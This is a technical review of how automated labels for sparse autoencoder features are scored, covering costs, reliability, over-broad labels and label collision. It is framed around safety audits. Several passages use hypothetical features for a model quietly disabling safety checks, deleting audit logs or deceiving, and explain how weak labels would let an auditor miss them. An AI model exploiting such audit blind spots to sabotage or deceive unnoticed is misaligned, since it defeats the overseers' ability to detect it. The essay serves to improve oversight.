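Paulo and colleagues estimated what it costs to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding costs about $50. The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, and the companies that sell access to the strongest closed models do not provide these. Anyone who wants to use such a model as the scorer therefore has to use the token-by-token form.

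Scoring labels for the 12 million live features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $70,000 using detection with Llama and about $2.2 million using token-by-token simulation. Even detection would cost roughly thirty times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing the labels. But a developer of frontier models could easily afford detection, so cost is not a good reason to leave labels untested.

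To see which scores match human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages, using four options that ranged from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. They averaged the ratings for each feature and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the resulting ranking with the ranking under each score. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

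| Method | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 features, a correlation of 0.69 could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.79, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between fuzzing and the bottom two is probably real. But the top rating was about token activation, which favours methods that work token by token. The raters also judged how well a label fitted a given text, not how much other text it would fit, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether a label is too broad.

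People and models agree more closely when they do the same task. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), both had to pick out the one passage in a set that did not belong with a feature's activating examples. Across 56 features, their accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.85. People picked the right passage 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test doesn't use labels, so it measures whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, not whether the explainer described that pattern correctly.

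### Rare features and balanced tests

A typical detection test has about as many activating passages as inactive ones, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages in real text. This difference can make a poor label look very good.

Take a label with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, meaning that the scorer wrongly predicts activity on one in ten inactive passages. On a balanced test of 200 passages, it gets 90 of the 100 activating passages right and 90 of the 100 inactive ones, and scores 90%. Now suppose that the feature fires on one passage in 10,000, and apply the label to a million passages. The feature is active on 100 of them, and the label picks out 90. It also picks out 99,990 of the other 999,900. So 90 predictions out of 100,080 are right, or about 1 in 1,100. In general,

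precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of passages on which the feature fires. When π is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on whether f is tiny too. Some false positives come from careless scoring and not from the label, but the test can't tell these apart.

In this example, half of the label's predictions would be right only if f were about 0.009%, or one error in 11,000 inactive passages. A test with 100 inactive passages cannot measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer makes no errors on them, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and then only 0.3% of the label's predictions would be right.

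In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which measures give a lower score to an over-broad label. They took the correct concept for a neuron, added random inputs until it covered twice as many, and checked whether the score fell by at least 0.001. Recall never fell. Balanced accuracy fell for 54% of neurons, AUROC for 59% and top-and-random correlation for 60%. Correlation over a uniform sample and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2pr/(p + r), each fell for more than 99%.

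The failures came mostly from neurons that rarely fire, and SAE features are sparse by design. If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000 and its label covers all of those passages plus an equal number where the feature doesn't fire, F1 drops from 1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy drops only to 0.99995.

These results also cast doubt on the early simulation scores. Oikarinen and colleagues think top-and-random sampling explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found fairly low F1 scores for some of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels.

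A high detection score means that the label fits most of the sampled text on which the feature fired, and separates it from random text. The feature may still fail to fire on nearly all other text the label describes. For example, a feature might fire when a model quietly disables a safety check during routine coding, but be labeled "software maintenance". Nearly all its activating passages would be about software maintenance and few random passages would be, so the label would score well, but a search of the labels for sabotage would miss the feature.

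A low score is harder to interpret, because the label may be poor, the scorer may have made mistakes, or the feature may have no short description. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, and Paulo and colleagues devised a separate intervention score for those.

Measuring precision directly would take a much larger test. To show with reasonable confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.009%, the scorer would have to classify about 33,000 inactive passages without a false positive. With Llama 3.1 70B, this would cost about $2 per feature, or more than $20 million for 12 million features.

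Choosing the inactive passages more carefully takes fewer resources. Random passages rarely contain the word "stop", so they almost never test whether a "stop" feature fires only when "don't" comes before the word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 hard negatives per feature, which are inactive passages where another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a discrimination score that tests whether a label distinguishes its feature from the features most often active on the same text.

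## Whether scores repeat, and whether they separate real features from random ones

An auditor can use a label's score only if it is both reliable and valid. A score is reliable if it comes out about the same when somebody repeats the test with different but equally good choices, such as another random sample of passages. It is valid if it measures whether the label describes the feature correctly. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a test with no passages that would expose an over-broad label will give that label the same high score every time.

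### Two measures of agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much features differ from one another with how much a single feature's score moves between runs:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between features, and W is the variance of one feature's scores across runs. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score in every run. When it is near 0, a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good.

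As an invented example, suppose a first run scores three features and the second run comes out in one of two ways:

| Feature | First run | Second run, same order | Second run, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ICC with the first run | | 0.88 | −0.38 |

The averages are the same in both cases, but in the second case the worst feature has become the best. Estimates from small samples can fall below zero, which in practice means no reliability. The ICC in the first case is below 1 because this version of the ICC counts a drop shared by all features as disagreement.

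Top-k Jaccard lift measures how much more two runs agree on the best features than chance would predict. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. If two runs on 250 features share two of their top ten, the index is 2/18, or 0.11. For two random lists, the index would be about k/(2N − k), where N is the number of features, which gives 10/490, or 0.02. The lift is the observed index divided by the index for random lists, here 5.4. A lift of 1 means the runs agree no more than chance would predict.

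### Repeating the whole pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues applied both measures to SAEs for Pythia-160M, a very small model, and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. They varied one choice at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random samples of ten passages, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, with a new label for each sample.
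- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original label and three rewordings, all tested on the same passages.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
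| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label barely changes its simulation or detection score, so the scorer seems to respond to the label's meaning. A new draw removes nearly all the agreement, though it should matter just as little. Fuzzing is unreliable even under rewording, even though it was the score that best matched human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison.

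The lists of best features are no steadier. Under a new draw, the top-ten lift for detection was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, and for simulation it was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. With samples of this size, two draws shared on average less than one of their ten best features. The detection lists on Pythia shared about nine of their ten features under rewording.

Average detection scores don't show how much individual features' scores change. Across the five draws, Pythia's average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, and Apertus's was 0.60 every time. Pythia's average simulation score, however, ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Judging from the published averages and spreads, that variation alone would have limited the ICC to about 0.56, even if the features had kept their order perfectly. The actual ICC was −0.02 and the lift was at chance, so the order of the features must have changed too.

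One Pythia feature got nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, from all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, the variation in simulation score must have come mostly from the test passages. Comparing the wording of labels from different draws is therefore no substitute for scoring them again.

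Low agreement between corpora is easier to explain, since a feature may really behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. In one of their examples, a Pythia feature got a label about bacterial species and infection from the Pile, and one about computer viruses from GitHub code. Both labels had simulation scores of about 0.8 or more. An auditor searching for malware would find this feature only if the labelling corpus had included code.

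The study's main result is that the four pipeline choices together accounted for far more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, which matters for papers that compare designs. The design's share was 15% for detection on Apertus and at most 3% everywhere else. These shares leave out the differences between individual features, so they are little help in judging how far to trust a single label.

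### How strong the evidence of instability is

The study used small samples of 100 to 267 features per condition, with only one scorer and one layer per model. The same model wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which could have understated how much rewording changes the scores. But when van der Ben and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

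A bigger problem is that the ICC depends on how much the features differ. Each detection score came from 20 yes-or-no answers, so it could move only in steps of 0.05. Under a given draw, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05, or one passage in twenty. When features are this close together, even a little noise greatly lowers the ICC. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an ICC of 0.5 if the features' true scores have the same spread, and 0.9 if they are spread three times as widely. The low detection figures therefore mean that this test could not tell one label from another, not that scores fluctuated widely. A test with more passages might do much better.

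The set-up may also partly explain the simulation result. The prompt printed in the paper asks for one number per passage instead of one per token, which would leave very few data points for each correlation. The corpus had 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, and only 143 of 258 Pythia features had ten activating passages in the Pile sample. A larger corpus would probably give common features steadier scores, but rare features in a dictionary of millions will often have as few examples as the features tested here.

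Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that anyone can run before relying on scores. The check repeats the evaluation several times with one choice varied, preferably the draw, and requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and a top-k lift of at least 2. None of the four scores passes under new draws on either model. I would still not abandon the scores on this evidence alone, since the check takes few resources to run and scores from a better-resourced pipeline might pass it.

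### Labels for random features

Reliable scores would not be enough if meaningless features also scored well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for trained language models with SAEs for models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. Automated label scores did not distinguish the two groups.

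Features from a random network can score well because the network still receives real text, and a given word always enters it as the same list of numbers. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for the word "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" would be correct. The score would be a valid measure of the label, but it would not be evidence that the model had learned anything. An auditor who sees a high score may therefore be looking at a feature that only tracks words in the input.

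Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, and compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
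- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that decide when each feature fires are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

For each version, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 random live features, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then judged 50 activating and 50 inactive passages per feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Some of the best-scoring features in the restricted SAEs had sensible labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

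The 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. Its encoder trains freely, and a label score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Its decoder can also learn, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this rules out only a close match.

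The frozen encoder is the fairer test of whether random features get good labels, and scores do drop there, though not for every feature. If three in ten random features score above 0.7, a label's score of 0.75 is poor evidence that the model uses the feature. The label may well be accurate anyway, since a random direction in a trained model's activity can line up by chance with a real pattern in text.

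Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their restricted SAEs match normal ones on other tests too. With three training runs per version, normal SAEs did significantly better than restricted ones in 41 of 60 comparisons on two tests, one of finding concepts and one of editing facts. The label scores came from a single run, so they lack this check. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

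Another experiment used artificial data whose true features were known. It packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and made some far rarer than others. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Packing features this tightly causes more interference than a real model of 2,304 dimensions would have, so the percentages may not apply to real models. The bias towards frequent features is still a problem for anyone looking for a rare dangerous one, and no label score would reveal that it was missing.

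### What an audit of the benchmarks found

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, including its automated label score. Chanin ran the label score five times with different random seeds, and each run scored 1,000 random features from a Gemma Scope dictionary. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs. When every run used the same 1,000 features, the standard deviation fell to 0.002.

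This is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' finding, because errors on single features mostly cancel in an average. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.002 in an average of 1,000 scores corresponds to about 0.06 in a single score. With errors of that size, single scores can distinguish a very good label from a very bad one, but they can't rank labels of similar quality.

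Chanin also damaged a smaller Gemma Scope dictionary in two ways. He shuffled the decoder directions, so that each feature fired as before but contributed some other feature's direction. Separately, he replaced the encoder with a random one that had about as many features active per token. The last column shows a test called RAVEL, which edits one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, and checks that the others stay the same:

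| Version of the SAE | Label score | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the label score, although it broke the link between what each feature detects and what it does. A feature labeled "deception" could therefore keep a perfect score even if its direction has nothing to do with deception. Using a random encoder lowered the score by about 0.1, so label scores do separate trained features from random ones on average. These averages cover 200 features and varied by about 0.01 between runs, which suggests that the 0.02 gap in Korznikov and colleagues' single-run comparison could be noise.

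Tests that change the model's activity can detect damage that label scores miss. Paulo and colleagues found that their intervention score, which rates a label by the feature's effect on the output, separated SAE features from random ones. But these tests can fail too. On RAVEL, Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the normal one scored 0.72. Even the SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.64, probably because its decoder was free to adapt. RAVEL also selects a whole set of features to edit, so a good result doesn't validate any single feature.

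Chanin could not check label scores against a known truth, because the artificial features he used for other benchmarks have no meaning in words. Label scores did rise as SAEs trained, as a sensible measure should. But the scores of four deliberately dissimilar SAEs differed by less than twice the usual change between checkpoints of the same SAE. When SAEs differed in one setting, their label scores were not a reliable guide to which was better.

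### How much one score is worth

An auditor who has a single score for a single label should pull it towards the average. If m is the average score for the dictionary, the best simple guess for the feature's score on a new draw is

m + ICC × (score − m)

For detection on Pythia, m is about 0.62 and the ICC is 0.18, so a feature that scores 0.75 on one draw will probably score about 0.64 on the next, because most of its apparent advantage was luck. With an ICC this low, an audit that set aside the lowest-scoring tenth of features as uninterpretable would be choosing them largely at random, and a dangerous feature could easily be among them.

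Averaging over several draws helps. The ICC of an average over n draws is

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws at Pythia's figure and 40 at Apertus's. With 20 passages per draw, and at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 12 million features would cost roughly $200,000 to $560,000, excluding the cost of writing new labels. Rescoring only a sample of the features that the search did not flag would cost much less.

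Each draw in the calculation combines a new label with a new test, because van der Ben and colleagues changed both at once. An auditor checking one published label should keep its wording fixed and change only the passages, but nobody has yet measured how reliable that would be. More draws of the same kind would also not fix the validity problem. For example, if the safety-check feature is labelled "software maintenance", forty draws of strong examples and random text would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong label.

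## Labels that are too broad or shared by many features

The usual labeling method encourages over-broad labels, such as "software maintenance" for the safety-check feature. The explainer's prompt contains only text on which the feature fires, so a general description fits the examples as well as an exact one.

### Why an over-broad label scores well

Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that, in OpenAI's work on neurons, the over-broad label "stop" got a high score for a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

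Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and that out of a million passages, 1,000 contain "stop" and 50 of those activate the feature. The label "the word 'stop'" then has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. A detection test with 100 random inactive passages has only about a 9% chance of including a "stop", so the label scores 100% in about nine tests out of ten. If the 100 inactive passages instead come from the 950 in which "stop" follows some other word, the scorer wrongly marks all of them as active, and accuracy drops to 50%, no better than guessing. The exact label, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", scores 100% on both tests.

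Gao and colleagues warned that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because features become sparser and more specific. A small dictionary might have one feature for "stop", while a larger one might have separate features for "don't stop", "bus stop" and "stop" as a command. An explainer could label all three "the word 'stop'", and the label would have perfect recall for each.

Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues tried describing features with token patterns instead of English. Their method takes a passage that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and then replaces tokens with padding to see which ones matter. Checking the resulting patterns against large amounts of text takes little compute. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, but only 0.06 and 0.05 for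 another. Token patterns can capture "stop" after "don't", but they are little use for a feature that responds to concealment in any wording, which is the kind that safety auditors most want to find.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes a new explainer, gives two more recent examples from Neuronpedia. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but passages written from that label did not activate it. Another was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but actually fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* treats this second label as a hallucination. It also looks like an extreme case of an overly broad label, because "hates" is a third-person singular verb and the label is therefore true whenever the feature fires. Both examples are used to demonstrate the new explainer, so they don't show how common such labels are.

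### Finding text that should not activate the feature

Hard negatives like the "stop" passages are easy to find when a feature depends on a single word. For most features, researchers need another way to find text that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature.

Researchers can test a label by asking a model to write new text from it and checking whether that text activates the feature, as Puri and colleagues' clarity measure does. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 for 300 labels from a GPT-2 dictionary, with ten sentences per label, and found that for a significant fraction of labels the sentences failed to activate the feature. Either the labels left out necessary context or the model wrote poor sentences. An over-broad label can also pass by chance if the model happens to use a narrower phrase that activates the feature, such as "don't stop", in every sentence.

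Another option is to search existing text for near misses. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They tested labels on inactive sentences chosen for their similarity to the activating ones, which exposed biases in existing methods. They also replaced the single description with a structured set of components, which leaves room for features with several meanings, and used a tree-based explainer to refine each label over repeated rounds. They report that both changes improved the labels. Hard negatives like these inactive sentences could help with writing labels as well as testing them, because when the label "stop" fails, the explainer can use the failures to add "after 'don't' or 'can't'".

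Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested the label "reasoning". Researchers often find such features by comparing their activity on text with and without reasoning. A simplified mathematical analysis suggested that sparse training can favour a stable cue that accompanies reasoning over the reasoning itself, which varies much more. The test therefore inserts tokens into text to see whether they alone activate the feature, and uses a language model to look for counterexamples. If a feature responds to a cue such as "wait", the label "reasoning" wrongly includes reasoning that lacks the cue and excludes uses of the cue where no reasoning takes place.

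The dictionary itself is also a source of hard negatives. EleutherAI suggested using passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction, but its early version did not properly handle passages on which both features fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used only passages on which the feature under test was silent. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels and Mistral Small 24B scored them, and then the two swapped roles. The table gives the average AUROC for 100 random features per model, using ordinary SAEs:

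| Model | Qwen labels, random negatives | Qwen labels, hard negatives | Mistral labels, random negatives | Mistral labels, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Scores fell for all eight models with both explainers. A score of 0.68 means the scorer ranks an activating passage above a hard negative only about two times in three. The labels for Gemma 2 9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2 when tested against random text, but the two sets score equally against hard negatives, so the apparent advantage came from distinguishing the feature's general subject from other text.

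Some of the drop may come from scorer errors, or from neighbouring features that no short description could separate. But the dictionaries in this experiment held at most 16,384 features. In a dictionary of millions, the nearest neighbours should be closer, which would probably make the test harder.

An auditor can use the gap between the two scores to find labels that are too broad. Suppose the label "software maintenance" scores 0.95 against random text and 0.55 against other text about maintenance. The feature must be responding to something narrower that the label leaves out, perhaps the disabling of a safety check, and someone should inspect it. But if the average label scores 0.1 lower against related text than against random text, a large dictionary will contain too many such gaps for people to investigate them all.

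### Many features with the same label

The three "stop" features also illustrate label collision, where distinct features carry the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (May 2026), Jordan McCann measured collision among labels that human experts had written for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The labels cover 722 features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

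The experts used only 235 distinct labels for the 722 features. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other, and 40.3% shared one with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. In their notes on some of these, the experts recorded that one feature fired in algebra, another in scientific contexts, and another in several languages. Anyone who searches only the labels will miss these distinctions.

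To measure how much a set of labels narrows things down, McCann defines descriptive resolution, the amount of information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to:

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features and nₐ is the number with label a. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one feature, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The sum is the average uncertainty left after reading the label.

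Take eight features, whose labels divide them into groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Picking out one of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A label from the group of four leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A label from the pair leaves 1 bit, and a unique label leaves none. On average,

(4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 + (1/8) × 0 + (1/8) × 0 = 1.25 bits

remain, so the resolution is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits out of a possible 3, or 58%.

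For the 722 features, the resolution is 6.65 bits out of 9.50, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. That figure gives large groups less weight than a plain average of group sizes would, because it averages logarithms. On a plain average, a feature picked at random belongs to a group of more than 20, mostly because of the "plural nouns" group.

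### Why detection scores miss collision

A detection score depends only on one feature's label and activations, so "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for each of the 101 features. McCann proves that two features with the same label must get the same score if they fire on the same test passages, but concedes that the result is trivial in form. Real features with the same label will rarely fire on exactly the same passages.

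McCann also describes collision as independent of the other known faults in labels, which seems too strong. If one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in scientific prose, "plural nouns" is too broad for both. Using each feature's text as hard negatives for the other would lower both scores. If the two features fire on exactly the same text, no description of when they fire could separate them, and they can differ only in how strongly they fire or how they affect the output. Much of collision is therefore over-breadth, observed across the whole dictionary. Counting shared labels is still worthwhile because it needs only the list of labels and very little compute.

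The remedy McCann proposes, discrimination scoring, is a hard-negative test built from named neighbours. For a feature f, it finds the k features whose activity overlaps most with f's. For each neighbour g, it draws pairs of passages, where t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. The scorer reads f's label and estimates the probability J that f fires on each passage. The score is

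D(f) = (1/k) Σ P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

summed over the k neighbours. With the algebra feature as f and the scientific one as g, the label "plural nouns" fits both passages equally well and would score about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

McCann's estimate that the cost is roughly 32 times that of a detection score looks too high. It assumes eight neighbours and four pairs for each, which makes 64 passages to judge, while Paulo and colleagues' detection test already uses 100 per feature. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, McCann's multiple would put the cost for 12 million features at about $2.3 million. If the scorer can read several passages per prompt, as it does in detection, the cost might be closer to $45,000, plus the computation needed to find the neighbours.

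McCann has not run the test on any labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides the closest evidence. Its hard-negative test also drew negatives from neighbouring features, but chose the neighbours by decoder direction. The average of 0.68 on that test suggests that many automated labels would do poorly at discrimination too.

McCann's alternative, which needs less compute, divides each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. The method is too crude to be much use, because changing one word of a label would remove the whole penalty without making the label any more specific.

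### Whether automated labels collide as often

The 82% figure should not be applied to a whole dictionary, because the features are not a random sample. The fifteen most common labels cover 326 of the 722 features, and all concern grammar, such as plural subjects, singular verbs, "she" and "he". A collection with so many features from one small area will repeat its labels. McCann gives this as the main reason why the Gemma features, with a resolution of 62% of the maximum, share labels more often than the Pythia features, with 81%. The paper lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747 rather than 722, and the single duplicate it mentions does not explain the difference.

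Pooling two models and many layers makes the problem look larger than it would be for someone working with one dictionary. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two models, an average of five or six per place. Some repetition across layers may also be harmless, if a model carries the same concept from one layer to the next. But ten features within a single place share the label "she". And a developer who followed Anthropic's sketch would label dictionaries on every layer, so they would also have to deal with repeats across layers.

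McCann expects automated labels to be shared between features at least as often as human ones, because explainers are given fewer examples and tend to produce generic descriptions that score well. McCann infers this and leaves testing it to later work, and there is reason to doubt it. The human labels average three words, while automated labels often run to a full phrase or sentence. Longer labels rarely match word for word, and McCann counts only exact matches, so automated labels could easily appear to be shared less often than human ones. "Plural nouns" and "nouns in their plural form" would count as different labels even though an auditor learns the same thing from both, so a fair measurement would have to group labels by meaning.

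The size of the dictionary supports McCann's expectation. Even if explainers could write short descriptions with a million clearly different meanings, which seems generous, 12 million features would average 12 per meaning.

When several features share a label, statements about "the deception feature" are unreliable. An auditor might find a feature with that label, watch it while the model works and see that it never activates. If seven other features have the same label, the finding covers only one of eight, and the model could be deceiving someone with any of the others active. McCann suggests reading every claim that a model "uses a deception feature" as a claim about one unidentified member of the group. The problem is easy enough to fix when the label is alarming, because a person can search for it and open all eight features. Harmless labels are harder to deal with. If 5,000 features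 are labeled "software maintenance" and one of them fires when the model disables a safety check, even an auditor who suspects this has 5,000 features to open, and nothing in the labels shows where to start.

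## Features with several meanings and features that fail to fire

More exact wording would fix the label "the word 'stop'", because that feature has one meaning and the explainer described it too loosely. Better wording helps much less when the problem is in the feature itself. Some features respond to several unrelated things, so a short label has to leave something out. Others seem to have one clear meaning but fail to activate on much of the text that expresses it.

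### One label for two meanings

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose the explainer labels it "Socrates". If the test uses random text and the mentions occur independently, 100 passages of 32 tokens will contain neither name about 73% of the time. In those cases, the scorer correctly predicts that the feature never fires, and the label gets a perfect score.

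Detection tests avoid this by deliberately including activating passages, but how much that helps depends on how common each meaning is. If half of the activating passages mention Los Angeles, the label scores poorly, with a recall of 50%. If only 2% mention it, a test with 50 activating passages has about a 36% chance of including none of them, and the label's average recall is still 98%. If the feature fires more strongly on Socrates, a test that uses only the most strongly activating passages may never include Los Angeles.

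An auditor who reads the label "Socrates" would wrongly conclude that the feature has nothing to do with Los Angeles. That mistake is harmless, but the second meaning could also be deleting audit logs, and a search of the labels for that behavior would miss the feature.

The explainer is usually forbidden to list several interpretations, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes a method that allows a feature to have several labels. The method takes passages from several points high in the activation range, groups them by similarity of meaning and writes a label for each group, so Socrates and Los Angeles could each get their own label. However, the researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance, and a meaning that appears only in weak activations would still go unlabelled.

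### Whether dominant features have worse labels

Zhang and Wang also tested whether labels are worse for the features that account for most of a dictionary's activity. They define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

If three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 60%. They averaged each feature's dominance over tokens and used the averages to sort the features in each dictionary into quarters.

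The evaluation covered more than 600 SAEs, mostly for models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and drew 20 features from each quarter. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote a label from each feature's 20 strongest passages. It was then given only the label and three other passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the feature's range, and ranked them by activation strength. A feature's score is the share of 20 such sets that the model ordered entirely correctly. Three passages can come in six orders, so guessing would score about 17%. Every set includes text on which the feature is active, so a label cannot pass simply because the test never sampled the feature firing.

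The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. This is a small gap, equivalent to less than half a question out of 20 per feature. It also depended on the type of SAE, which mainly determines how training keeps features sparse:

| SAE type | Accuracy for the most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
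| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 (not significant) |

Zhang and Wang suspect that the gap vanished for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs because the default settings left too many features active at once, which spreads the activity more evenly. Their tests on artificial data, where they controlled sparsity, support this for JumpReLU, since all 15 of its SAEs showed a significant gap. Only 3 of the 15 Gated SAEs did, so the explanation looks weaker for them.

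The gap for dominant features remained when labels could run to 60 words instead of 15, so the word limit alone does not explain it. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. On six SAEs, it ranged from about 3 to 19 points, depending on which models wrote and judged the labels. In public dictionaries for the larger Qwen3 models, only 42% to 50% of SAEs showed any gap in this direction, no more than expected by chance.

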